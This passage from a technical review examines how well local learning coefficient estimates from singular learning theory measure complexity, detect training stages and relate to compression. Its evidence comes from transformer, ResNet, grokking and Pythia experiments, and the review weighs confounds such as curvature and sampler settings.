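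Wang and colleagues also estimated the LLC of the whole network on other datasets. For most of these datasets, the LLC curve had nearly the same shape as on the training data and was only shifted up or down. Among scientific abstracts, mathematics gave the highest estimates, followed by computer science, physics and economics. Wang and colleagues did not find this order surprising, but differences in curvature or slope could produce it as easily as differences in complexity.

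### The multigram circuit

The most ambitious use of the refined estimates was to look for a mechanism nobody had described. A single attention head can learn simple multigrams, but more complicated ones may require coordination between heads in both layers. Wang and colleagues suspected that this coordination would displace some of the simple multigrams layer 0 had learned first.

To measure what the heads had learned about simple multigrams, Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and used it as the data distribution. The loss was the divergence between its predictions and those of the two-layer network. The estimates for each head were similar to the ordinary ones early in training, but fell relative to them in all heads from about the third of the five stages that Hoogland and colleagues had identified. The heads with the largest relative fall included the multigram heads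 in layer 0, although ablation suggested that these were still mainly predicting multigrams. Wang and colleagues inferred that these heads had shifted from simple multigrams to supporting the heads in layer 1.

Another explanation for the fall is that the two-layer network begins to behave differently from a one-layer network at about the same time. As their predictions diverge, the loss measured against the one-layer model develops a slope at the two-layer network's weights. With the study's settings, a plain slope with a gradient of length g lowers the estimate by 4.5g². The estimates could therefore fall even if the heads had forgotten nothing, and without the gradients it is impossible to tell how much of the fall this explains.

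The other evidence for the circuit does not depend on the sampler. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped predict the ends of words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transformation". By the end of training at step 50,000, it helped close brackets, as did head 1:5 in layer 1. Predicting "ago" after a phrase giving a length of time had also moved, from head 0:0 to head 1:0.

Wang and colleagues tested the connection between the layers with path patching, which changes a signal along only one route through the network. They ablated the layer 0 multigram heads, recorded the resulting output of head 1:5, and inserted it into an otherwise normal run. On synthetic sentences with nested brackets, this raised the loss from about the point in training they had predicted. On sentences without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training.

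They also used the weights to measure how strongly each layer 1 head reads from the output of the layer 0 heads. For all the layer 0 multigram heads, the connection to the layer 1 multigram heads weakened early in training and later strengthened again.

These results are good evidence that the heads cooperate on nested brackets. The refined estimates helped the researchers decide where to look, and estimates do not have to be accurate for that. The experiments with other seeds covered only the curves and the clustering, so the evidence for the circuit comes from a single training run.

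### Can the ranking be trusted?

Wang and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee that the estimated values for transformers are accurate, but they say they have reason to believe that a head with a higher estimate than another also has a higher true coefficient. To support this, they can point to the accurate results on deep linear networks and to earlier studies in which the estimates followed the development of small networks.

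Comparing heads is also easier than comparing networks. All the heads in a layer have weight matrices of the same shapes, and the comparison uses one checkpoint, one dataset and one set of sampler settings. This removes several possible sources of bias, but not the bias against shallow directions, which depends on each head's curvatures.

As with the two networks compared earlier, a head with many shallow directions could get a lower estimate than a head with fewer, steeper ones, even if its true coefficient were higher. This problem could not show up in the tests on deep linear networks, because their spring was far weaker relative to nβ. Induction heads and multigram heads do different things, so there is no particular reason to expect their curvatures to be distributed the same way. Repeating the ranking with several values of γ would check for this problem directly.

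### A test in a billion-parameter model

Ji and colleagues ran the most thorough independent test so far of estimates for individual components. They used Pythia-1B, which has 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward layers, and estimated the LLC of all 144 components at 154 checkpoints. The task was to predict the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. They first intervened on the network, without using the LLC, to identify 26 components that carry out the task.

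They avoided two of the problems described above. They measured loss as the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum. They also counted a sampled set of weights only if the network's predictions stayed nearly the same. Standard SGLD failed this condition because it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the predictions. When the spring pulling the weights back toward the checkpoint was strong enough to prevent this, it almost entirely determined the samples.

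At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues compared LLC estimates from a different sampler, a Metropolis chain, with the damage done by removing each component. The rank correlation was 0.64. It fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, although they had not checked that the same components handle brackets there. Neither figure measures how well the estimates rank the true coefficients, because damage and λ are different quantities. They point out that a single weight that scales an output has a coefficient of 1/2 whether removing it does great harm or almost none.

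Within the region where predictions stay the same, the estimate depended almost entirely on curvature. At one representative setting, terms beyond the quadratic changed a typical component's estimate by about 0.03%. Raising nβ/γ made shallower directions contribute to the estimate, and when nβ/γ was high, each tenfold increase in it multiplied a typical component's estimate by about four. So for these components, no range of settings gives a stable estimate that one could identify with λ.

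Ji and colleagues also asked whether a component's curvature and importance change at the same times in training. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in the trace had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the damage from removing the component. The median correlation was 0.50 when they replaced the component's own damage with the median for all 144 components, so most of the relationship reflected changes across the whole network.

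At high nβ/γ, the estimate becomes a count of the constrained directions, and this count was more specific to each component. Its correlation was 0.40 with the component's own damage and 0.13 with the median. But for the 26 components known to do the task, the correlation was only 0.09. As these components became more important, their existing constrained directions became steeper, while the number of these directions changed little. Even a perfect measurement of λ would miss this steepening.

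The SGLD estimates that strayed outside the region still followed the development of the network's ability to track the distance to the last unmatched bracket, with a correlation of 0.46. None of the local measurements followed it. The SGLD estimates had almost no relationship with the trace, but had a correlation of 0.50 with a measure of how the loss departs from a quadratic. An estimate can therefore be a useful signal of development even if it doesn't measure the local coefficient, and this may also be true of the curves for the sixteen heads.

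### Susceptibilities

More recent work uses the same samples to measure how a component responds to a change in the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, call this response a susceptibility. Suppose the data shift slightly towards code. The distribution of sampled weights shifts too, which changes the average rise in loss from moving the weights of a particular head. The susceptibility is the rate of that change, divided by nβ. It can be calculated without sampling again on the new data, because it equals

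χ = −Cov(rise in loss from the component, loss on the new data − loss on the original data)

where the covariance is taken over the sampled weights. Replacing the new data with a single token in its context gives a separate value for every token. A negative value, relative to the average for that head, means that changes to the head which raise the overall loss also tend to make that token less likely. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the head helps to predict it.

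An error in the loss at w* doesn't affect the susceptibility, because adding a constant doesn't change a covariance, but in an LLC estimate the error is multiplied by nβ. The spring, however, distorts the susceptibility more than it distorts the LLC estimate. In a quadratic bowl, a direction that contributes half of what it should to the LLC estimate contributes only a quarter of what it should to the susceptibility, because the covariance depends on the square of the variance.

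Baker and colleagues measured susceptibilities for the same sixteen heads. The values barely correlated with the loss on each token or with the effect of ablating the head. The researchers take this as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information, but pure noise would also barely correlate with either. More convincingly, the values varied across heads and datasets, and the same token could have a positive or negative value depending on its context.

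They then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in the values. In layer 1, the first pattern accounted for 99.14% of the variance and the second for 0.39%. The later steering work relies on this model's second pattern, which connects repeated sequences in the data with the induction heads. Because that pattern accounts for so little of the variance, it needs to be checked with evidence that doesn't come from the sampler.

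*Patterning* provides one by using the measurements to change how a network trains. Giving more weight to the tokens most strongly associated with the second pattern made the induction circuit form earlier, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. This is strong evidence that the susceptibilities identified the right tokens, but weaker evidence about the size of the susceptibilities, since any method that found the same tokens could have had the same effect.

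The second experiment in *Patterning* tests the theory more directly. Transformers trained to recognise balanced brackets can learn to check the nesting or merely to count the brackets of each kind, and both methods fit the training data perfectly. The researchers calculated how each training example affects the LLC of the two solutions, then changed the data to raise the LLC of the unwanted one. This altered the proportion of networks that learned each method. Predicting this change requires assuming that ordinary training prefers the solutions a Bayesian learner would prefer, which *Patterning* acknowledges is a hypothesis. The most influential examples were strings that were almost nested or had almost equal counts, which would also help to distinguish the two methods under many other theories.

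Researchers made another such check on a map of tokens. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes each token in context by its sixteen susceptibilities, one for each head, and plots the results in two dimensions. Tokens made of spaces form a protrusion that the paper calls a fin. By changing the training data, the *Patterning* researchers stunted this fin and produced a similar one for delimiters. However, the clusters on such a map partly reflect the data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) notes that sequences with similar roles in the data should have similar susceptibilities, and that this similarity in roles doesn't depend on the model.

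The choice of what to measure can also change the conclusion. Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer on grids in which a path of occupied squares always connects the bottom to the top, and asked whether sparse or crowded grids teach this rule better. The susceptibility calculated from every square was negative for sparse grids and positive for crowded ones, and approached zero at every density as training went on. They interpret this as the network adjusting to the range of densities in its training data, which doesn't show which grids teach the rule better. When they included only the losses on squares that had to be occupied to complete a path, the susceptibility was positive throughout training and larger for sparse grids. They predicted from this result that sparse grids would teach the rule faster, and retraining confirmed it.

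## Whether the estimate measures complexity

Lau and colleagues present the LLC as a measure of a network's complexity. That word has several meanings, and even a perfect estimate of λ would directly measure only one of them, namely how precisely someone has to set the weights of a given architecture to keep its loss low. Another is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the same outputs. People also call a solution simple when it generalises, meaning it predicts well on new data.

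The complexity of a dataset can differ from the λ of a network trained on it, and from how well that network generalises. For example, a table of sums modulo 53 has 2,809 entries, but a one-line program generates them all. A random table of the same size usually has no such program and takes about 16,000 bits to write down. A network can learn either table, and its λ will depend on its architecture as well as on the table. A network that only memorises the sums in its training set will generalise badly whatever its λ.

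Singular learning theory connects λ to generalisation through the λ/n term in a Bayesian learner's expected error, but it has no general theorem connecting λ to program length.

### Skalse's criticism

Skalse (2023) argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise.

1. A large network can represent many functions that fit its training data but predict badly on new data. Networks can even fit random labels.
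2. Trained networks usually predict well anyway, so something must favour simple functions over complicated ones that fit equally well.
3. Singular learning theory shows that a Bayesian learner with enough data favours weights with low λ.
4. This explains generalisation only if weights with low λ compute simple functions.
5. The theory does not imply that they do, because its assumptions also hold for models in which complicated functions have the lower λ.

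Skalse illustrates the last step with a polynomial that has 15 weights:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

According to Skalse, the more complicated solutions have the lower λ here, because more directions in weight space leave them unchanged. But the rules for sums and products give a λ of 5/2 for every polynomial in this family, provided the data cover at least five different inputs. The loss then behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. Each coefficient has its own weights and adds 1/2 to λ whether its correct value is zero or not. However, at the most degenerate points the multiplicity m is 11 for the constant function f(x) = 1 and 7 for x⁴, so the low-loss volume shrinks slightly more slowly for the simpler function.

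The example therefore fails, but the fifth step does not depend on it. Lau and colleagues wrote a reply to Skalse that contains a valid example. Let f₁ be a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ a random lookup table. Their model has one weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x)

The model computes almost exactly f₁ near w = 1, where its squared error grows as the square of the distance from 1, so λ = 1/2. It computes almost exactly f₂ near w = 0, where the error grows as w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. If f₁ and f₂ differ by 1 in mean square, 56% of the possible weights have a squared error below 0.0001 when the truth is f₂, the random table, but only 0.13% do when it is f₁, the simple function. A Bayesian learner using this model would favour the table.

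Lau and colleagues conclude that the LLC measures complexity relative to a model. They accept Skalse's point that a preference for low λ cannot by itself explain why networks prefer simple functions, because that would be circular. But they find their own example contrived. The weights of a real network act more like a program's source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions, so they think λ might depend little on the architecture. They offer this as an unproven direction for research.

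Daniel Murfet, one of their co-authors, discussed the criticism with Skalse in the comments. Murfet separated the question of how a model with more weights than examples can generalise at all from why neural networks in particular do. He thinks the theory comes close to answering the first question and is far from answering the second. Skalse agreed, and also thinks that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. The two therefore disagree mainly about how much the theory helps explain that link.

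Skalse prefers another explanation, in which the probability that randomly drawn weights produce a particular function falls exponentially with the function's complexity, and training behaves roughly like drawing weights at random until they fit the data. This explanation concerns the volume of weights that compute a function, whereas λ describes how fast a volume shrinks. Foré replies in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* that such work also studies singular models, and that researchers could investigate whether it gives bounds on λ.

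Skalse's other main objection is that the theory's results concern unlimited data, where classical statistics already explains generalisation. According to *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the theory's approximation can also be very inaccurate for networks with many weights and a realistic amount of data.

### Training settings for an image classifier

Lau and colleagues tested whether estimates agree with other signs of simplicity by training ResNet18 on CIFAR10 with different learning rates (0.005 to 0.2), batch sizes (16 to 1,024) and momentum values (0 to 0.9). They changed one setting at a time and used five random seeds. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy. Most networks reached a training loss of about zero, so training loss could not have been used to distinguish them. Repeating the learning-rate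 and batch-size experiments with momentum gave similar results.

These experiments are not fully independent. To a first approximation, the amount of noise in training depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size and by one minus the momentum. The learning-rate experiment varied this ratio 40-fold, the batch-size experiment 64-fold and the momentum experiment 10-fold, so all three may show the same effect of noisier training. Because every batch-size run lasted 100,000 steps, the number of passes through the data also varied, from 32 at the smallest batch size to 2,048 at the largest.

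Noisier training could lower the estimate without changing λ. ResNet18 normally rescales the output of each convolutional layer to a standard size, so multiplying a layer's weights by a constant changes neither the predictions nor λ. Each plain gradient step is perpendicular to the layer's weight vector, so it makes the vector longer, and larger and noisier steps lengthen it faster. Doubling the weights divides the curvature by four. With the sampler settings of these experiments, a direction with a curvature of 0.26 contributes half of what it should to the estimate, and only 16% of what it should after the doubling.

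Confidence has a similar effect. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes and scores the correct one 5 points higher. The curvature of the loss with respect to that lead is 0.0066. If training raises the lead to 10, the curvature falls to 0.000045, although the classifier's decision hasn't changed. Two networks that classify every training image correctly can have very different estimates because one is more confident. Comparing their weight sizes and average scores, or rescaling both to a common size before sampling, would show how much this matters.

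In separate runs, Lau and colleagues added a penalty on the squared size of the weights, and stronger penalties also gave lower estimates. But they left the penalty out of the loss that the sampler used. Weights whose size affects the predictions, such as those of the last layer, settle where the gradient of the penalty balances the gradient of the ordinary loss. The sampler therefore starts on a slope, which is steeper when the penalty is stronger. Starting on a slope lowers the estimate, so this mismatch could explain part of the drop. Including the penalty in the sampler's loss would remove the slope, but it would also add curvature in every direction, so the new estimates would need a different interpretation.

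### An optimiser that looks for low free energy

Lau and colleagues also compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with entropy-SGD, a training method that minimises the local free energy instead of the loss alone. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each on MNIST, 80 times with each method. Entropy-SGD gave lower estimates, as they had predicted. With both methods, the estimates varied little between runs and were around 1,000, although the network has 1,863,690 weights.

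This is a useful check that the estimate changes in the right direction. It is weaker evidence that the estimate measures complexity, because the free energy that entropy-SGD minimises contains λ. Entropy-SGD is designed to find flat regions, and the sampling-based estimate also indicated that the regions it found were flat. Lau and colleagues did not use this experiment to compare how well the two kinds of network generalise.

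The value of 1,000 is also hard to interpret. It is about 0.1% of λ for a regular model with as many parameters, which would be half the parameter count. But the true coefficient could be much larger, because each chain had only 400 steps of size 0.00001. With the standard β, a direction needs a curvature of about 0.04 to make half its full contribution to the estimate by the end of such a chain. The networks misclassified fewer than one training image in 10,000, so they were probably confident and their loss was probably very flat in most directions.

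### Compressing language models

A network that tolerates small changes to its weights should be easy to compress, because its weights can be stored less precisely. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues developed this idea in theory and tested it on language models.

The theory builds on minimum description length, the principle that the best model gives the shortest total message when a sender transmits the model and then the data encoded with it. Urdshals and colleagues proved that a code exists whose message exceeds the shortest possible average length by about λ log n, the same penalty as in the free-energy formula.

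The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that the model can represent the true distribution exactly. The code assigns short codewords to functions that occupy a large volume of weight space. It therefore measures complexity relative to the architecture, so a function that a short program can compute can still have a long codeword.

To connect λ to practical compression, they consider rounding every weight to a grid. They argue informally that, for a loss tolerance t, each weight needs about (λ/d)·log₂(1/t) bits, where d is the number of weights. The argument requires a grid cell to have no more volume than the low-loss region. But a cell that meets this condition can still extend outside the region if the region is long in some directions and narrow in others.

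They tested the prediction on the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, using checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. For each checkpoint they found the strongest compression that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Other tolerances gave similar results.

| Compression method | What they measured | Relation to the LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range chosen to minimise loss | Grid levels needed | Linear over selected checkpoints, R² of at least 0.98 |
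| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Grid levels needed | Rises, but the linear fits are worse |
| Factorising weight matrices | Share of parameters needed | Mostly rises, but levels off late in training for the largest model |
| Noise in proportion to each weight | Noise tolerated | Mostly falls, as expected |
| Equal noise on every weight | Noise tolerated | No simple pattern |
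| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Share of heads needed | Loss curves too irregular to compare |

The results for rounding are the best evidence that LLC estimates for large language models relate to something practical. They cover models of very different sizes, and a measurement that involves no sampling ranks many checkpoints in the same order as the LLC estimates.

However, Urdshals and colleagues calculated the high R² values after excluding points that did not follow the line and late checkpoints where they suspected unstable training. For the models with 14 million and 70 million weights, they also excluded the checkpoint at step 90,000 because the rounding method failed on it.

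The number of training steps is a more serious confound. In most of the models, the estimate and the number of grid levels both rise smoothly during training. Plotting the levels against the training step gives curves similar to plotting them against the estimate. Any quantity that rises steadily during training would correlate with compressibility in the same way, and the linear fits don't separate the effect of λ from that of training time. A better test would compare networks of the same architecture trained for the same number of steps, but with different data or learning rates.

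Both measurements may also reflect curvature. Rounding to a grid with spacing h moves each weight by a random amount with variance of about h²/12, which raises a quadratic loss by h²/24 times the trace of the Hessian. The sampler used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, so a direction needs a curvature of 10 to contribute half of what it should. If most directions are much shallower than that, long chains of plain SGLD would give an estimate of 0.05 times the trace. The two measurements would then agree even if neither depended on λ.

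But the loss was probably not quadratic over the region the sampler explored. Urdshals and colleagues report estimates in the hundreds. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means the sampled networks' loss averaged 3.3 higher than the trained network's, far beyond the 0.5 allowed for compression. The sampler was also preconditioned and its chains had at most 200 steps, so it did not move every weight equally. This may explain why tolerance to noise added equally to every weight had no simple relation to the estimate. Urdshals and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the weights change in size during training.

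The formula's predicted values are also far too low. With λ = 300, 410 million weights and a tolerance of 0.5, it gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight, whereas any rounding method of this kind needs at least one bit. The estimates may be much lower than the true coefficients, or the constants that the formula omits may dominate at such a large tolerance. Urdshals and colleagues list such low values for networks with millions or billions of weights as a serious problem with current estimates. The correlation therefore supports using the estimate to compare checkpoints of one model, but it does not confirm that the estimated values are correct.

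### Learning a rule and memorising a table

Modular addition makes a good test because the same small network can either learn the rule or memorise the examples. Early experiments from 2023 compared networks that had learned to add a and b modulo p with networks trained on a random table in which swapping a and b left the answer unchanged. The random table has no rule to learn, so the second group could only memorise it.

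The estimate grew linearly with p for addition and roughly as p² for the random tables, where it was close to the number of memorised entries plus a constant. This is the most direct evidence that estimates can follow program length, because the length of the shortest program for a random table also grows as p², while the program for addition hardly grows. The estimates for addition were about twice what the researchers expected for a network with a single addition circuit. The networks learned several such circuits, but the number of circuits had little effect on the estimate. At the largest p, networks from different runs had between four and seven circuits, and their estimates were within about 10% of each other.

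The experiment covered a narrow range. The quadratic fit was good up to p = 25 and worse above that, where the networks struggled to memorise the whole table. The addition experiments mostly used larger values, so the two groups of experiments barely overlapped in p. The two groups also involved different tasks, so they don't show whether the estimate can distinguish two solutions of the same task.

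### Grokking

Grokking allows such a comparison. A network first memorises its training examples and predicts badly on others. Long after its training accuracy has reached 100%, it suddenly generalises. If generalising solutions are simpler than memorising ones, the estimate should fall at that point.

The theorem about λ/n does not predict this fall, because it concerns minima of the population loss. A network that has only memorised its training set has a high loss on new examples, so it is not at such a minimum. Cullen and colleagues therefore apply the theory to the loss on a fixed training set. Among solutions that fit the training set equally well, a Bayesian learner would favour those with lower λ, but this preference does not determine when gradient descent moves from one solution to another.

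Cullen and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden units and a squaring activation on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. On average, the estimate peaked after the networks had memorised the training examples, then fell as accuracy on new examples increased. The sampler used only training examples, so accuracy on new examples could not directly affect the estimate.

The trace of the Hessian peaked and fell at about the same time as the estimate, so the estimate could have fallen because the network's loss became flatter, even if λ did not fall. After the networks had generalised, the estimate kept falling while the trace rose. Cullen and colleagues take this as evidence that the solution kept getting simpler while its remaining important directions became steeper. But the estimate would also fall if many shallow directions flattened while a few steep ones steepened. Repeating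 the estimates at several values of γ would help distinguish these explanations.

Applied directly, their formulas for λ also predict a change in the wrong direction. With K hidden units, λ would be at most pK/2 for memorising solutions and would equal K(3p − 1)/2 for generalising solutions. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, λ should therefore rise from at most 27,136 to 80,896 when the network generalises.

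There are two likely reasons for the contradiction. The memorising formula assumes that the first layer is frozen, so it describes a model with fewer free weights. The generalising formula assumes that all 1,024 units do different things. Cullen and colleagues note that λ would be lower if several units were duplicates, in which case K should be the number of distinct units. That number would have to be 343 or less for the generalising value to fall below the upper limit for memorising. Without a measured count of distinct units, the formulas do not establish that the generalising solution has the lower coefficient.

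In the 2023 experiments, the researchers also tracked the estimate during training, restricting the sampler to directions perpendicular to the gradient. They reported that the estimate closely followed the loss on new examples. A reader replied that nothing in the curve clearly marked when the network began to generalise, and that the falling training loss could explain the changes.

### Tests with weak or negative results

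Lakkapragada tested the stronger prediction that the time between memorising and generalising depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Larger drops in free energy went with longer delays, as the hypothesis predicts, but the relationship was weak. The idea comes from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states, but this test used only the difference in free energy between the states. Lakkapragada lists estimating the barrier as future work.

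The same test on 60 toy models of superposition was inconclusive. The fitted line sloped in the opposite direction, and a cruder way of detecting the transitions reversed the slope again.

Lakkapragada also measured how the estimate changes as a task becomes harder. The task was to compress and reconstruct 100 numbers that varied in only r dimensions, and the estimate grew almost perfectly linearly with r (R² = 0.998). But the narrowest layer of the network also had r units, and each additional unit added 257 weights and biases. The estimate may therefore have grown because the network became larger, not because the task became harder. Keeping the narrowest layer at 100 units while varying r would separate these two effects.

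Another of Lakkapragada's experiments, reported only in a footnote without numbers, contradicts the expected pattern, in which models that generalise have lower estimates. A wide ReLU network learning a function made of sine waves memorised the examples, while a linear model with sine waves as inputs generalised. The ReLU network nevertheless had the lower estimate. Lakkapragada attributes this to the network's very high degeneracy, which fits the view that λ measures complexity relative to an architecture.

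Cullen and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained networks with different numbers of hidden units on modular addition. All the networks eventually learned the task. They compute essentially the same function, so the shortest program for it is the same and they generalise about equally well, but the final estimate grew in proportion to the number of hidden units. In the experiments from 2023, by contrast, the estimate rose only slightly when the number of weights tripled. The two groups used different architectures, losses and sampler settings, and nobody has tested which of these explains the disagreement.

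## Whether it detects stages in the training of language models

The estimate doesn't need to be as accurate for detecting stages as for measuring complexity. It can be wrong about λ at every checkpoint, provided that its curve changes shape when the network reorganises. Hoogland and colleagues (first posted February 2024, revised 2025) used the curve this way to divide the training of two small transformers into stages.

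### From Bayesian jumps to training stages

As a Bayesian learner sees more examples, its probability can jump from a solution with low λ to one with lower loss and higher λ. The learner's λ would rise abruptly at each such jump and stay constant in between. Hoogland and colleagues treat training steps as analogous to examples. By this analogy, the λ curve is flat while the network stays near one solution, and it rises or falls while the network reorganises. They expect larger networks to change more gradually, with only brief pauses between changes.

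The analogy fits both networks in one respect, since they see each training example only once and so every step adds new examples. But no theorem shows that gradient descent makes the same jumps as the Bayesian posterior. The posterior assigns probability to all solutions, however far apart they are, whereas gradient descent follows a path from its current weights. How long it stays near a solution depends on how steep the way out is, which λ does not determine. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, which relies on the same analogy, calls the lack of an established link between the posterior and gradient descent its primary theoretical gap. The main experimental support for the analogy comes from the toy model of superposition, where both the posterior and ordinary training switched between known solutions.

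Pauses in training can also be explained without free energy. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) studied transformers that learn to predict each token from the several before it. The loss plateaued near the values that simpler predictors achieve, such as one that uses only the previous token. The paper proves that the gradient nearly vanishes at weights that implement these simpler predictors, so training slows there. An LLC curve would probably flatten at the same points, whether or not free energy contributes to the pause.

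### How the boundaries are drawn

Hoogland and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, to fit a smooth curve to the estimates. They then calculate the curve's slope against the logarithm of the training step, because changes slow down as training goes on. They define a stage boundary as a checkpoint where this slope is zero. If the curve levels off and then continues in the same direction, the slope may never reach zero. In that case they mark the point where it is closest to zero, if it is within a chosen tolerance.

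The boundaries between stages depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance and whether time is measured on a logarithmic scale. Once a researcher has made these choices, a program can find the stages without further judgement.

Turning points, where the curve changes direction, depend less on these choices than pauses do. The slope against logarithmic time is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number, so both slopes are zero at the same steps. A pause can move or disappear when the time axis or the tolerance changes. But turning points are weaker evidence for the Bayesian analogy, because any smooth curve that rises and then falls has a maximum, even if the network never settles near a solution.

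### Five stages in a small language model

The main language model has two layers of attention heads and 3,355,016 weights. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. They saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and used every tenth one for most of the analysis. The rule gave four boundaries, which divided training into five stages, and they then looked for changes in the network's behaviour and structure that matched those stages.

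| Stage | Steps | What the other measures showed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions approach bigram statistics, which use only the current token |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | The network starts to use position and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads attend increasingly to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads become induction heads, and predictions improve later in the text |
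| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The boundary at step 900 has the best support. The gap between the network's predictions and the bigram frequencies in its training data was smallest at about that step, only 0.3 nats above the minimum possible. Removing positional information barely changed the loss before the boundary but increased it afterwards. The network also improved after the boundary on common three- and four-token sequences, relative to the same positions in ordinary text. These three changes are closely related, though, since a network that has learned all it can from bigrams can improve only by using more of the text.

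The boundary at step 8,500 also has some support. During the following stage, two heads increasingly attended to an earlier occurrence of the current token, and the loss on the 500th token of a text fell relative to the loss on the 50th. The boundary at 6,500 is harder to connect with a particular event. Some first-layer heads had already begun to attend more to the previous token during LM2, and the two heads that matter for induction continued to do so through LM3 and LM4. The LLC estimate fell during LM3. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may be the reason, but leave this for future study.

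Five training runs with different random seeds all had stages LM1 to LM4. In three of them, the rule also divided LM5 into further stages. Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusion from these extra boundaries because the estimates are noisy late in training. The repeated runs are good evidence that the shape of the curve is reproducible. The comparison covers only loss and LLC curves, so it does not show whether the same behavioural changes accompanied the boundaries each time.

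A one-layer version of the model also finished learning bigrams, began to use position and started to improve on longer sequences at step 900. This was again a boundary between stages, but the second one, as the estimate had already started to fall at about step 400. Hoogland and colleagues did not closely investigate why it fell. As in stage LM3 of the larger model, a bump in the loss followed the fall in the estimate.

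### Five stages in a regression transformer

The second network has 51,717 weights and learns linear regression from examples in its input. Each input contains up to eight pairs (x, y), generated by a hidden rule that changes from one input to the next. The network has to predict y for each x. Training lasted 500,000 steps.

| Stage | Steps | What the other measures showed |
|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | The network learns to predict about zero, the best guess without examples |
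| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | It learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | It gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalisation weights in the final layer shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The shrinking spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | No significant change found |

The estimate rises in the first two stages and falls in the next two, so the boundary at 40,000 is a turning point. The boundaries at 1,000 and 126,000 are pauses that depend on the tolerance. All five seeds gave the same stages, with very little variation.

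Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the shrinking normalisation weights explain part of the late fall in the estimate. When one of these weights reaches zero, some of the weights after it no longer affect the output, which lowers λ. They acknowledge that this argument requires the normalisation weights to become exactly zero.

The estimate can fall long before that. Suppose a normalisation weight shrinks from 1 to 0.1. The curvature of the loss along a weight it multiplies then falls by a factor of 100, say from 20 to 0.2. At this experiment's settings, that weight's contribution to the estimate drops from 0.48 to 0.08, while its contribution to λ remains 1/2. The curve would therefore fall as the weights shrank, even if λ had not changed.

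Existing theory does not explain why the coefficient should fall. The usual Bayesian jump lowers the loss but raises λ, and deep linear networks also learn progressively more complex solutions. When two solutions have equal loss, a Bayesian learner prefers the one with lower λ, so it would not have concentrated on the more complex one first. Hoogland and colleagues regard a full account of these stages as an open problem.

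### A solution that appears and then fades

Carroll and colleagues tested the Bayesian explanation on a transition whose two solutions are known in advance. They trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on regression problems drawn from a fixed set of M hidden rules, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768, and also on a version with unlimited rules. A network can either memorise the M rules and work out which one fits the examples, which gives the lowest loss, or use ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules.

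With up to 128 rules, the networks ended close to the memorising solution, and with 362 or more they ended close to ridge regression. With 16 to 128 rules, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their loss on new rules fell and later rose. The loss was lowest at step 2,570 for 16 rules and at step 14,700 for 128.

Carroll and colleagues explain this as a changing balance between loss and λ. With few rules, memorising should have lower loss and lower λ, so training should go straight to it. With more rules, memorising should still have lower loss but higher λ, so a Bayesian learner would start with ridge regression and switch later. As the number of rules M grows, memorising's advantage in loss shrinks, which delays the switch. In the earlier example of two minima whose coefficients differ by 20, reducing the loss difference from 0.01 to 0.001 would delay the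 switch from about 19,800 examples to about 248,000.

The estimates at the end of training broadly agree with the explanation. They increase with the number of rules, M, and begin to exceed the estimate for ridge regression at about the value of M where the temporary solution first appears. They stop increasing above 32 rules, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect. The chains for the networks with few rules had also not settled by the end of the run, so the estimates for those networks are probably too low. The explanation predicts low values for the same networks, so this bias may account for some of the agreement. Longer chains would show how much of it remains.

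The Bayesian account also predicts that every network with a finite number of rules will eventually leave ridge regression if memorising achieves a lower loss, but the networks with 362 or more rules never did. Carroll and colleagues consider four possible explanations without settling on one: limits on what the network can represent, too little training, loss of the ability to change late in training, and a difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. Too little training seems less likely for networks near the threshold, since the one with 256 rules was closest to ridge regression at step 29,700 of 150,000.

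They also estimated the LLC throughout training, which gives the clearest available check for missed transitions. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the LLC curve spikes at about the step where the loss on new rules is lowest. For larger intermediate values, the spike is weaker or absent, although the networks' behaviour shows that they made the same transition. In those networks, the transition happened close to when the estimate generally falls late in training, and this fall may have hidden it.

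### How strong the match is

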